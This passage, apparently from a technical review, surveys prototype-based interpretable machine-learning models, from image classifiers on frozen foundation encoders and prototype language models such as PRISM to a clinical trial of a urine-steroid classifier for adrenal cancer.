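| 200 bird species (CUB) | DINOv2 | 86.3% | 89.6% | 6 | 74 |
| 196 car models | DINOv2 | 92.4% | 88.2% | 7 | 76 |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays (AUC) | RAD-DINO | 0.861 | 0.884 | not reported | not reported |

A reviewer could look at ten matches for each of the 74 bird prototypes in about 74 minutes. But accuracy falls by 3.3 percentage points on birds, and AUC falls by 0.023 on X-rays. The gain on cars may come from the extra network in front of the prototypes, which the linear head lacks.

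Like PIP-Net, ProtoFM doesn't use projection, so the patches shown only illustrate its prototypes. Turbé and colleagues tested its explanations on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts, which let researchers measure how much each part matters. ProtoFM's average score was 0.92 out of 1, higher than any of the 24 combinations of model and explanation method in the original benchmark. Its consistency was only 0.65, below PIP-Net's. But PIP-Net's consistent prototypes were often uninformative, since it scored zero on a test of whether explanations identify the parts that distinguish one class from another.

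In the same tests, an average of 504 prototypes had some influence on ProtoViT's result, but a typical display shows only three or four. Across prototype networks, the displayed prototypes often account for less than half of the class score. Turbé and colleagues propose printing the actual percentage.

ProtoFM was tested on at most 200 classes. Mannix, Hodgkinson and Bondell (2024) tested *ComFe* on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, using a frozen DINOv2 encoder, and reported accuracy competitive with comparable black-box methods. ComFe summarises each picture as five components, such as a bird's head, its wings or the background, and compares these with 6,000 prototypes. Half belong to the classes, with three per class, and the other half represent uninformative background. Someone checking a single prediction therefore has at most five components and three class prototypes to compare, though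 nobody could quickly review all 6,000 prototypes.

A small transformer produces the five components, using every patch in the picture. Evidence can therefore leak between components in the head as well as in the encoder, so an isolation test has to cover both.

The design by Zhu and colleagues clusters each class's patch vectors from a foundation model and uses the cluster averages as that class's prototypes. Its 89.2% on birds is about the same as the linear head's 89.6% in the table, though the figures come from different studies. It lost 33 points in the isolation audit, when Tomczyk and colleagues encoded its regions separately. The design also fine-tunes the encoder to make the patches cluster better, so it isn't fully frozen.

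### Learning prototypes before the labels exist

Each of these heads needs labels to learn its prototypes or assign them to classes, and labels are scarce in medicine. In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) learn a bank of 1,000 prototypes from unlabelled data and attach labels later. They tested it on electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and sound, not photographs, but its central steps are not specific to either kind of data.

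The program scores each prototype against each diagnosis by taking its average activation on recordings with the diagnosis, subtracting its average on recordings without it, and dividing by the typical spread. If the spread is 0.1, a prototype that averages 0.7 with the diagnosis and 0.4 without it scores 3. One that averages 0.9 and 0.8 scores only 1, because it responds almost as strongly to recordings without the diagnosis. The program then assigns 14 prototypes to each diagnosis, using none twice and choosing the allocation with the highest total score. Projection replaces each prototype with a real segment from a recording with that diagnosis, and a logistic regression learns the final weights. With the encoder frozen, this takes seconds on an ordinary processor.

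On PTB-XL, a collection of ECGs with 71 labels, frozen ProtoSSL reached an average AUC of 0.881. A prototype network trained from scratch with labels reached 0.900, and ProtoSSL with fine-tuning reached 0.911. The fairest test of how prototypes affect accuracy is to compare frozen ProtoSSL with a simple classifier on the same encoder, without a prototype layer. The simple classifier did better on four of six datasets, mostly by a modest margin. On EchoNext, one of the six, using 83 prototypes per label closed the gap when there were at least 8,000 training recordings. But EchoNext has 12 labels, so this used 996 of the 1,000 prototypes and gave up most of the selection in exchange for accuracy.

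Seven final-year medical students judged prototypes from the frozen version of ProtoSSL and from the network trained with labels. They accepted 91.4% of ProtoSSL's prototypes as good examples of the diagnosis, compared with 66.4% of the other network's, even though the other network was more accurate. When shown a prototype paired with a new ECG, they found 82.9% of ProtoSSL's pairs convincing, compared with 67.9% of the other network's. Both models had classified all 20 test cases correctly, so the study can't show whether good-looking prototypes would also make errors more convincing.

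Song and colleagues applied Zhu and colleagues' clustering to a large pretrained ECG model, but the resulting prototypes worked no better than random ones, so a good encoder was not enough by itself. Clustering may work better on images, where foundation models already separate the parts of an object.

### Storing every image

The other approach is to store whole cases instead of learning prototypes. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues, 2024) stores the DINOv2 vectors and labels of all 1.28 million ImageNet training images and classifies a new image by a weighted vote of its nearest neighbours. Each neighbour's vote is 1/(2 + rank), where the nearest has rank 0, so the five nearest have votes of 0.50, 0.33, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.17. If the first two are huskies and the other three are wolves, husky wins by 0.83 to 0.62, whereas a plain majority vote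 would choose wolf. Accuracy levels off as the number of neighbours rises, whereas it fell under earlier voting rules, which gave distant neighbours too much weight.

| Method with the largest DINOv2 encoder tested | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour alone | 81.1% |
| Vote weighted by rank | 83.6% |
| The same, with unreliable images given less weight | 84.1% |
| Linear head | 86.3% |
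| Gemini 1.5 Flash, shown the 50 nearest neighbours | 88.5% |

Classifying with stored examples therefore scores two to three points lower than a linear head. The last row scores higher than both. The neighbours clearly help, because Gemini scored only 69.6% without them. But a language model has replaced the vote, so the 50 neighbours are only input to Gemini and no longer explain the answer.

The gap is larger on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, where the vote scored 58.8% and the linear head 71.3%. On sketches, the vote did better, scoring 61.5% to the linear head's 59.3%. A builder can't assume that the small gap on ordinary test images will hold in unusual conditions.

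A smaller encoder can make up for its size with a larger memory. The 21-million-weight DINOv2 needed all 1.28 million images to match the accuracy that the 300-million-weight version reached with about 70,000. With only one stored image per class, or 1,000 in all, the larger encoder was right 59% of the time. This is a reason to choose the larger encoder when the memory must be small enough for people to inspect, even though its measure of similarity is more opaque.

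Geirhos and colleagues also extended the memory to about a billion images, and accuracy kept rising. Another network, with 22 billion weights, labelled most of those images, so a displayed neighbour might have a label that no human has checked. In a safety-critical setting, the display should show the source of each label.

The strongest argument for storing examples is that people can update the classifier without training it. When Geirhos and colleagues added images of 64 new classes, the classifier correctly labelled about 87% of test images from those classes, and its accuracy on the original 1,000 classes stayed at 83.6%. Deleting an example is also simple, because people only have to remove it from the stored set. But if the encoder was trained on that image, traces may remain in its weights, so a hospital that may have to honour deletion requests should keep patients' images out of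 the encoder's training data.

The program can also find bad records in the memory by classifying each training image using all the others and counting how often each stored image contributes to a wrong answer. Reducing the votes of the images that did so most often produced the 84.1% in the table. As with editing the pump records, this risks reducing the influence of rare, dangerous cases, because a case surrounded by ordinary ones will often vote for the wrong answer for its neighbours.

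### Do stronger encoders have more readable features?

Mannix and colleagues chose DINOv2 partly because they expected nearby patches in its latent space to have similar meanings. If they were right, better encoders might close the similarity gap without extra work. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea on people, using six vision transformers.

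They first used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a network's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Like prototypes, these features are supposed to be recognisable to a person from examples. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps, and an artificial image designed to activate it. Some then clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the feature to respond, while others described the feature in words. The analysis covers 13,400 answers from 377 people.

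| Encoder | Learned from | Pointing score (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | class labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

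All four foundation models scored below the ordinary network of the same size. DINOv2, the encoder behind ProtoFM, ComFe and the visual memory, came last on both measures of understanding, although people felt most confident about its features. Builders therefore can't rely on how clear an encoder's features seem when choosing one.

Colin and colleagues conclude that readability is unrelated to performance on standard tasks. With only six models, a correlation had to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant, so their data can't rule out a moderate relation. The estimated correlations for classification and segmentation were all negative, which doesn't support the idea that stronger encoders are easier to read.

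Features that responded to a smaller area of the image tended to be more readable, with a correlation of 0.91 between smallness and the pointing score. Models also did better if their broad categories matched people's, such as judging a buffalo to be more like a spider than like grass. Matching people on fine distinctions, such as between two butterflies, made no clear difference. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored well above DINOv2, so encoder developers can evidently improve readability if they aim for it.

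The test may have favoured the two ordinary networks, since they learned from class labels and the pictures came from ImageNet. The medical students' preference for ProtoSSL, which learned without labels, is also some evidence against the test's result. But the students judged whether a whole example was typical of a disease, not whether they could tell what a feature responds to, and an encoder could do well on one task and badly on the other.

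### Rules for gastrointestinal images

Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, turned prototypes into short written rules for an initial screening of endoscopy images for abnormalities. A frozen transformer divides each image into 196 patches. Clustering gives a few prototypes of normal and abnormal tissue, and the program describes each patch's similarity to them as low, medium or high. In one example, a patch counts as abnormal if it has high similarity to an abnormal prototype and low similarity to a normal one. The whole image counts as abnormal if at least half of its patches do.

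For one of the datasets, the capsule endoscopy images in KID, the program produced 35 rules with no more than six conditions each. Scoring these rules reproduced the classifier's decisions exactly. The next table gives the AUC for telling abnormal images from normal ones, with the same encoder design trained on two different collections:

| Encoder trained on | Test images | Rules | Nearest prototypes | Linear head |
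|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gastrointestinal images | KID | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Gastrointestinal images | Kvasir-v2 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet | KID | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet | Kvasir-v2 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

The linear head performed about as well with either encoder, but the performance of the rules and the nearest prototypes dropped more on Kvasir-v2 when the encoder had not been trained on medical images. A linear head can ignore irrelevant features by giving them small weights, but a method that measures distance in the frozen space cannot reweight the features, so its performance depends more on the choice of encoder.

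Three details limit what a doctor can learn from the rules. First, the similarity to a prototype is calculated relative to all the others, so with two prototypes, distances of 1 and 3 give the same result as distances of 10 and 30. Like relative similarity in LVQ, it can't show whether the tissue is close to any prototype. Second, some prototypes affect the score without appearing in the rules' conditions. Adding prototypes therefore didn't lengthen the rules, though it raised the AUC on KID from 0.78 to 0.85. Third, in training for these tests, every patch of an abnormal image was labelled "abnormal", including patches of healthy tissue. A small polyp can't cover half the picture, so the classification must often depend on the tissue around it. Clinicians have not yet tested the rules.

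Applying the rules to artificial polyp images generated by StyleGAN showed that one prototype matched none of their patches, though it matched 10% of the patches in real polyp images. A developer who planned to train on the artificial images would then know which kind of tissue was missing, which an accuracy figure couldn't show.

### Is a readable last step enough?

In all these systems, a person can follow the votes, sums or rules, but not the encoder that determines which images are close. The survey *Explainability and vision foundation models* calls the position of such encoders ambiguous, because they are hard to interpret but researchers use them to build explainable models. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) calls the interpretability of prototype models deceiving, because nothing requires their measure of similarity to match people's.

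The objection has force because almost every image classifier ends in a comparison, and would count as interpretable if that were enough. A linear head takes the dot product of the image's vector and a weight vector for each class. If all the vectors have the same length, the dot product depends only on the angle between them, as ProtoFM's cosine does. Each weight vector is then a prototype for its class, so a black box with a linear head would count as a prototype classifier.

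Zimmermann and colleagues propose DINO-QPM, an alternative without prototypes. It learns 50 features shared by all classes and defines each class by exactly five of them. Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird have four in common, and the fifth feature of Brewer's blackbird responds to the beak, which birdwatchers also use to tell the two apart. The model was more accurate than DINOv2 with a linear head. Its class definitions are much easier to read, but the same objection applies because its features also come from a frozen DINOv2 and an additional trained network.

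Defenders can argue that people can check the encoder's judgements without being able to explain how it makes them, which is a stronger argument than saying the encoder is good. A radiologist can't explain how her visual system recognises the edge of a tumour, but she can point to the edge and to earlier cases that looked the same, so colleagues can check her judgement and see whether she is consistent. Comparing an image with stored cases allows similar checks on the encoder. An auditor can remove the matching region and see whether the similarity falls, ask experts whether the pairs match, or delete a case and predict exactly how the vote will change. A linear head's weight vector doesn't allow these checks because it doesn't correspond to a case that anyone can look at. Freezing the encoder also helps because it then can't learn new shortcuts from the task's training data, although the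 head can still use any shortcuts the encoder already represents.

The reply holds for some claims but not others. The design guarantees that these five stored images produced the vote, however opaque the encoder is. The claim that the evidence came from the bird's head is about the encoder, and IsoPartFormer shows that a builder can enforce it without understanding the weights. But no design guarantees that the network matched the head for a reason an ornithologist would accept, and the human tests give little reason to assume it did. So a builder can honestly describe such a model as one whose final decision people can trace and correct. Calling the whole model interpretable requires evidence about its similarity measure, which the builder has to collect again for each new encoder and each new kind of image.

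## Building language models from prototypes

A language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each prediction is a classification, with the text so far as the input and the tokens in the vocabulary as the classes. A typical small vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, 250 times the number of species in the bird dataset. With ten prototypes per class, as in ProtoPNet, the model would need half a million prototypes. Sharing prototypes among the classes doesn't solve the size problem, because 16,384 shared prototypes, each with a weight for every token, would need about 820 million weights.

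Most texts can also continue in more than one reasonable way. After "it can be fixed with a little", a story might continue with "help", "glue" or "patience". A training text contains only one of these, so a stored case shows which word one writer chose but not how likely the others were.

### Text classifiers and the nearest-neighbour model

Researchers first used prototypes to sort whole texts into a few classes. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming and Qu, 2019) describes ProSeNet, which encodes a text as one vector and compares it with prototypes, each tied to a real training text by projection. The similarity is exp(−d²), where d is the distance between the text's vector and the prototype. For the review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow", one prototype was "good food but worst service", with a similarity of 0.69 and a weight of 2.1, and another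 was "service is really slow", with a similarity of 0.30 and a weight of 1.1. Each prototype adds its similarity times its weight to the score for "negative", so these two add 1.45 and 0.33. On short restaurant reviews, ProSeNet was 95.5% accurate, compared with 95.6% for the same kind of encoder without prototypes.

Ming and Qu also asked crowdworkers which of three prototypes, the model's best match and two random ones, was closest in sentiment to a new review. The majority chose the model's match for 62% of the questions, and individual participants agreed with the majority 67% of the time. (Both figures exclude the 13% of questions for which "none of the above" won.) The model therefore agreed with the majority almost as often as individual participants did, although the random alternatives made this an easy test.

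*Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, 2020) introduces ProtoryNet, which matches each sentence to its nearest prototype and passes the sequence of matches to a recurrent network. It needs only about 20 prototypes. A reader can follow the sequence of matches but can't see how the recurrent network combines them.

The nearest-neighbour language model, kNN-LM, uses stored cases to predict the next token. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a finished language model over its training text. For every token, they stored the vector of the preceding text and the token itself. To make a prediction, the program finds the 1,024 stored vectors closest to the current one. Each votes for its token with a weight of exp(−d), where d is now the squared distance, and the program mixes the result with the ordinary model's prediction:

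p = λ · p(neighbours) + (1 − λ) · p(model)

Suppose there are three neighbours, at squared distances of 1, 2 and 3, with the tokens "blue", "grey" and "blue". Together they give "blue" a probability of 76%. If the ordinary model gives it 30% and λ is 0.25, the final probability is 41%.

On a collection of Wikipedia articles, adding the neighbours cut perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. A model trained on 100 million tokens, with a store of about 3 billion, had a perplexity of 13.73, compared with 15.17 for a model trained on all 3 billion.

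kNN-LM is less satisfactory as an explanation. Nobody can read 1,024 passages for every token, and those passages supplied only a quarter of the prediction with the best setting of λ on the Wikipedia articles. The gain in accuracy also doesn't prove that the retrieved passages supplied missing knowledge. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) found that combining two internal representations of the text recovered 55% of the gain without retrieving anything.

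### How PRISM breaks down a prediction

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, avoid both the enormous table of weights and the enormous store. Their model, PRISM, keeps an ordinary transformer and changes only the output step. The transformer turns the text so far into a vector z, called the hidden state. An ordinary model multiplies z by a matrix W to get a score for every token, then applies softmax. PRISM first compares z with its prototypes, of which the largest version has 16,384:

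cᵢ = (z · pᵢ) / (‖z‖ ‖pᵢ‖)

aᵢ = max(0, cᵢ) for the 32 closest prototypes, and 0 for the rest

It then uses the active prototypes to rebuild as much of z as it can, and calls the remainder the residual, r:

r = z − Σ aᵢ pᵢ

token scores = Wz = Σ aᵢ (W pᵢ) + Wr

Each prototype has its own fixed list of token scores, W pᵢ, and contributes to the prediction in proportion to its similarity. The prototypes share the matrix W, so this adds only 26 million weights.

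For example, let z be (3, 4) and the two active prototypes be (4, 0) and (0, 4.5). The similarities are then 0.6 and 0.8, and the residual is (0.6, 0.4). Suppose the row of W for "help" is (1, 0.5) and the row for "bit" is (0.3, 1).

| Contribution | "help" | "bit" |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype (4, 0) | 2.40 | 0.72 |
| Prototype (0, 4.5) | 1.80 | 3.60 |
| Residual | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Total | 5.00 | 4.90 |

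The prototypes alone score "bit" higher by 0.12, but adding the residual reverses the order, so a display without the residual would explain the wrong word.

The totals equal those an ordinary output step would compute from the same z. They would still match if random vectors replaced the prototypes, because the residual makes up any difference, so an exact sum is not evidence of a good explanation. For the explanation to be good, the prototypes must account for most of the score, and each must stand for a recognisable group of training texts.

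Training pursues both aims. It minimises

cross-entropy + λ_rec · mean ‖r‖² − λ₁ · C₁ − λ₂ · C₂

The cross-entropy applies to the actual next token, and the second term keeps the residual small. C₁ averages each prototype's highest activation in the batch of training text, which pulls every prototype towards some real hidden state. C₂ averages each hidden state's highest activation across the prototypes, which pulls every state towards some prototype. The largest model trained on web text used weights of 1, 0.25 and 0.05.

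Ley and colleagues tested these terms on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, using a model with 124 million parameters that activates 16 of its 1,024 prototypes. Without C₁ and C₂, the prototype that contributed most to "cake" in a birthday story favoured words such as "tiger", "gorilla" and "child". With them, the top prototype favoured "cake", "pastry" and "batter", and the cross-entropy hardly changed. Removing the residual raised perplexity from 3.5 to 6.6, while removing the prototypes raised it to about 11,000. The model's predictions on these stories therefore depend mostly on the prototypes, but the residual is too important to leave out of an explanation.

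PRISM drops the projection step that ties ProtoPNet's prototypes to real training patches. Ley and colleagues reason that a hidden state represents a range of possible next tokens, whereas the training text at that position contains only one. They instead treat each prototype as the centre of a group. In the large runs, the average similarity between a prototype and its closest real hidden state was between 0.94 and 1.00. The prototypes are therefore close to real cases, but the passages shown to a reader only illustrate them, as in PIP-Net.

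Adding prototypes to a finished model doesn't give the same result as training with them from scratch. When Ley and colleagues added prototypes afterwards on TinyStories, the average similarity to the closest real state reached at most 0.47, compared with 0.99 after training from scratch. Prototypes carried 60% to 72% of the support for the correct token, compared with 94%.

### Accuracy and training cost

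The next table compares PRISM with ordinary models that used the same transformer and were trained on the same 10 billion tokens. The score is the average over seven multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests.

| Training text | Parameters | Score, ordinary | Score, PRISM | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124 million | 44.23 | 42.91 | 21.45 | 23.56 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 350 million | 46.20 | 44.88 | 17.83 | 20.22 |
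| FineWeb-Edu | 760 million | 47.35 | 45.22 | 16.18 | 18.38 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6 billion | 48.89 | 48.95 | 15.24 | 15.96 |
| Nemotron-CC | 1.6 billion | 49.67 | 47.32 | 15.50 | 17.90 |

The tie at 1.6 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu comes from a later run with 16,384 prototypes, 32 of them active. The smaller models had 8,192 prototypes, 256 of them active, so the tie doesn't show that prototypes stop hurting performance as models grow. PRISM's perplexity is also higher in every row.

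Random guessing would score about 36 on these tests, so the 2.35-point gap on Nemotron-CC is about a sixth of the ordinary model's gain over guessing. PRISM reached 49.75 on that dataset only after training on 50 billion tokens, five times as many as the ordinary model. It needs little extra computation per token. On one graphics processor, the largest PRISM trained at 40,400 tokens per second, about 3% slower than the ordinary model's 41,500.

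### Tracing outputs to training data

The simplest way to trace a prediction is to look up the training passages that most strongly activate its prototypes. *PRISM* (Ley and Adebayo, 2025), an earlier account from the company Guide Labs, collects these passages in a single run through the data. They show what each prototype responds to, but not whether a particular passage changed the model's answer.

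Influence functions are meant to estimate that effect. They compare how a training passage pushes the model's weights with how the weights would have to move to change the prediction, and correct for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Doing this for every weight of a large model takes a great deal of computation. Ley and colleagues consider only the prototypes. A training position affects only the few prototypes it activates, so the program can store a short record for each position and score it later without running the model again.

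On the TinyStories model, this was 470 times faster than EK-FAC, an established method that uses all the weights. A fast version kept about 80% of the training texts that the full prototype calculation ranked in its top 5%. The rankings overlapped substantially with EK-FAC's, but EK-FAC is itself an approximation. A direct test would be to remove the highly ranked texts, retrain the model and check whether the output changes. Ley and colleagues leave such tests to later work and note that retraining would also change the layers that determine which prototypes become active. An auditor can therefore use the rankings to find passages worth reading, but not to prove that a passage caused an answer.

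### Changing the output through prototypes

Because each prototype adds to the token scores separately, a builder can strengthen or weaken it without retraining. Ley and colleagues froze the 1.6-billion-parameter model and used labelled examples to learn corrections based on the active prototypes. On four multiple-choice tests, average accuracy rose from 40.6% to 43.3%. Corrections based on features from a sparse autoencoder later fitted to the same model raised it by only 0.3 points. On yes-or-no and other two-choice tests, neither method helped consistently. On a question about what a light bulb produces besides light, the prototype correction weakened a prototype for colours, strengthened prototypes for electricity and heat, and changed the answer from "white light" to "heat".

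They also tried to suppress sexual content. A keyword search of the prototypes' favoured tokens flagged 86 of the 16,384 prototypes, and the program subtracted five times their contributions while the model wrote. Another language model rated 50,000 pairs of texts, one in each pair written with the change and one without, from 0 (little or no sexual content) to 2 (substantial). The average score for sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154, and none of the 555 texts that scored 2 without the change scored 2 with it. Ratings of the writing stayed about the same, at roughly 1 out of 2.

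Of the 17,170 texts that had scored 0, 2,060 scored higher after suppression. Some of that may be chance, since changing one token can change the rest of a text. One flagged prototype favoured the tokens "woman", "girl", "female" and "transgender", so suppressing it could distort harmless text about those groups. Ley and colleagues acknowledge such false positives and leave stricter filtering or human review to later work. Deleting a prototype from an image classifier carries the same risk, but in the language model each prototype affects the score of every token in the vocabulary.

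### Prototypes in every layer

PRISM applies its prototypes only after the transformer has run. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a model that puts prototypes inside every layer and replaces the self-attention that passes information between tokens.

Each layer has 32 prototypes, and each prototype controls a channel that carries information forward through the text. A token's similarity to the prototypes determines how much it writes to each channel. The channel keeps a weighted average of what earlier tokens wrote:

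mₖ(i) = Σ βₖ^(i−j) wₖ(xⱼ) V(xⱼ) / Σ βₖ^(i−j) wₖ(xⱼ)

Both sums run over the tokens j before token i. V(xⱼ) is the information from token j, wₖ(xⱼ) is the share it writes to channel k, and βₖ sets how quickly contributions to that channel fade. At β = 0.5, a contribution loses half its weight with each new token. At β = 0.9, it takes between six and seven tokens to lose half. Token i then reads from the channels according to its own similarity to the prototypes.

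Replacing attention in this way reduces accuracy. In the largest comparison, which used 12 layers, the Prototype Transformer had a perplexity of 29.5 (lower is better), compared with 25.8 for a model in the style of LLaMA, a widely used family of transformers, and 26.5 for Mamba, which also avoids attention. The Prototype Transformer scored 67.6 on a standard set of language tests and the LLaMA-style model 71.6, although the Prototype Transformer's writing was rated higher by a language model used as a judge. In smaller versions, lengthening the text from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens slightly improved the LLaMA-style model but raised the Prototype Transformer's perplexity from 80.7 to 83.0, probably because all the information a token receives from earlier text has to pass through the same few channels. However, the Prototype Transformer's computation grows only in proportion to the length of the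 text, and it generated text faster than the LLaMA-style model from 32,000 tokens onwards.

These prototypes are learned vectors that training never ties to stored cases. To interpret a prototype, Yordanov and colleagues look at the texts that activate it most. One prototype seemed to represent women, and disabling it reduced the probability of the word "women" by up to 16.6%, but by only 3.1% on average. GPT-5.1 counted an average of nearly four unrelated themes per prototype, slightly fewer than the 4.3 it counted for features extracted from the LLaMA-style model, but still far from one. Yordanov and colleagues warn against trusting the labels for prototypes too much. The design makes the flow of information easier to inspect, but it doesn't link an output to a past case that could justify it.

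### The limits of what prototypes explain

PRISM keeps its prototypes close to real cases, but it explains only the last step of the model's computation. One of its prototypes responds to text that leads up to a year, such as a passage about the Great Depression lasting "until America entered World War II in". Its top tokens are, in order, 1945, 1941, 1944, 1939 and 1940. If the model went on to write "1941", this prototype would explain why the next token was a year, but the reason for that particular year would lie in the other prototypes, the residual and the layers that computed the hidden state. Ley and colleagues propose adding prototypes to those layers too, but have not yet built such a model.

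The displayed training passages can mislead in the same way as a box drawn on a picture. A passage is usually about a dozen words long, but the hidden state can depend on up to 1,024 tokens of earlier text. For example, two hidden states might be close because both come from medical articles, while a reader thinks they are close because of a phrase the passages share. Hiding the earlier text and measuring the similarity again would test this.

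A person can't read all the evidence either. An answer of 300 tokens involves 9,600 active prototypes, counting repeats. Reviewing all 16,384 prototypes in the model would take about 273 hours at one minute each, the rate assumed earlier for images. Ley and Adebayo estimate that more than half of the 16,384 represent parts of words or grammar, which matter for predicting text but help little in judging whether an answer is sound.

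The labels save reading time, but another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote them from each prototype's favoured tokens and closest passages. Ley and colleagues describe the labels as lightweight summaries for navigation. A safety reviewer who relied on them would be trusting a second model to explain the first, so people should check at least the labels of the prototypes that matter most to the task.

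All these tests are also small by current standards. PRISM was tested only up to 1.6 billion parameters and 50 billion training tokens. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. Steerling-8B has five times as many parameters as the largest PRISM model and trained on 27 times as much text, but it uses concepts instead of prototypes. Madsen and colleagues used a program to extract more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and label the training text with them. Steerling-8B shows that a readable output step can work at that size, but it doesn't show that PRISM's prototypes would stay as close to real text or account for as much of each prediction.

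A builder who only needs to sort texts into a few classes can avoid many of these difficulties. The version of ProSeNet in Ming and Qu's user study had 80 prototypes that mattered. All were real reviews or parts of reviews, and one person could read them in an afternoon.

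## Deciding on use where errors are dangerous

Doctors often find a lump on an adrenal gland during a scan taken for some other reason. Most of these lumps are harmless, but a few are adrenocortical carcinoma, an aggressive cancer. About 65% of patients live at least five years if doctors diagnose it early, and fewer than 10% if they diagnose it late, according to the University of Birmingham (2016). Scans are poor at telling harmless lumps from cancerous ones. A prototype classifier that uses a urine sample can help, and its history is a good guide to the evidence such a classifier needs.

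### A trial with 2,017 patients

The cancer tends to release unusual amounts of the chemicals the body uses to make steroid hormones. The test measures steroids in urine collected over 24 hours, and a GMLVQ classifier compares the results with prototypes of the cancer and of adenoma, the most common benign lump. *Urine steroid metabolomics for the differential diagnosis of adrenal incidentalomas* (Bancos, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of a version that uses 15 steroids instead of the original 32. The researchers trained it on 139 earlier patients, 40 with the cancer and 99 with adenomas. The distances to the prototypes give a score, which places the patient at high, moderate or low risk. The researchers set the cut-offs so that the chance of cancer would be above 65% in the high-risk group and below 10% in the low-risk group.

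They then tested the classifier on new patients in a study called EURINE-ACT. They asked 21 specialist centres to enrol every suitable patient in order of arrival. Seven centres had instead favoured patients with large, suspicious lumps, and typically 35% of their patients had the cancer, compared with 3.9% at the other 14. The researchers left out the 101 patients from those seven centres, and another 51 whose samples went missing. Of the remaining 2,017 patients, 98 had the cancer. The laboratory ran the test without knowing the diagnoses, and the hospitals never saw the test results.

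| Urine result | Patients with the cancer | Patients with other tumours | Share with the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 83 | 157 | 34.6% |
| Moderate risk | 13 | 655 | 1.9% |
| Low risk | 2 | 1,107 | 0.2% |

### Why a high-risk result usually wasn't cancer

The classifier put 84.7% of the cancers in the high-risk group and only 8.2% of the other tumours. But there were almost 20 other tumours for every cancer, so the high-risk group contained 157 patients without cancer and 83 with it. Only 34.6% of the group therefore had cancer. That is still higher than the 19.7% among patients flagged by tumour size or by scan appearance.

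A hospital can redo this calculation for its own patients using odds. The likelihood ratio for a high-risk result is 84.7/8.2 = 10.4, meaning the result was 10.4 times as common in patients with the cancer as in the others. Before the test, the odds of cancer were 98 to 1,919, or 0.051. Multiplying by 10.4 gives odds of 0.53, which is a probability of 0.53/1.53, again about 34.6%. For a moderate-risk result the ratio is 0.39, so a patient told "moderate risk" was less likely to have the cancer than before the test, with the probability falling from 4.9% to 1.9%.

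The next table applies the same ratios to other groups of patients:

| Share with the cancer before the test | After a high-risk result | After a moderate result | After a low-risk result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (an invented general hospital) | 17% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 4.9% (the trial) | 35% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 29% (the training patients) | 81% | 14% | 1.4% |
| 35% (typical of the centres left out) | 85% | 17% | 1.9% |

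If cancer had been as common among the trial patients as among the training patients, all three groups would have fallen within the ranges the researchers intended. The lower share of cancers in the trial is therefore probably the main reason the high-risk group fell short of 65%. This calculation assumes that the classifier detects the same proportion of cancers everywhere, which may not be true, because centres that select suspicious lumps may also see cancers that are easier to recognise.

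Combining tests removes most of the false alarms. In the trial, 247 patients had a lump at least 4 cm across and a suspicious scan, and 95 of them (38.5%) had the cancer. Requiring a high-risk urine result as well narrowed the group to 106 patients, of whom 81 had the cancer (76.4%, 95% confidence interval 67% to 84%). This reduced false alarms from 152 to 25, but it also moved 14 of the 95 patients with cancer out of the top group, 12 to a middle group for individual review and 2 to the lowest group. For most patients, a "suspicious" scan meant a density above 20 units on CT, whereas guidelines used 10. The researchers assessed the new cut-off and the combined test on the same patients, so other hospitals need to confirm both.

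More seriously, the urine test put 30 of the 65 cancers among the "other tumours" in the low-risk group, which the table of results does not make clear. The training data contained only adrenocortical carcinomas and adenomas, so the classifier had no prototype for any other cancer. The combined test put 39 of the 65 in its lowest group. A doctor who reads "low risk" as "benign" could miss these cancers, but one who also looks at the scan has good reason to investigate, since scans looked suspicious in 63 of the 65.

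### What the prototypes added

Medical Brief reported that Michael Biehl, a computer scientist on the team, called the algorithm "transparent and interpretable" when the results came out. That description is reasonable, because a specialist can read prototypes made of 15 named steroids.

But the trial did not test that benefit. The hospitals saw neither the scores nor the prototypes, so the trial measured only the scores' accuracy. A black box that produced the same scores would have had the same results. The trial also didn't compare GMLVQ with other methods. In *Urine Steroid Metabolomics as a Novel Tool*, Chortis, Bancos and colleagues (2019), a team with many of the same members, used a random forest to detect the cancer's return after surgery. It reached 81% on both sensitivity (the share of recurrences found) and specificity (the share of recurrence-free samples correctly cleared).

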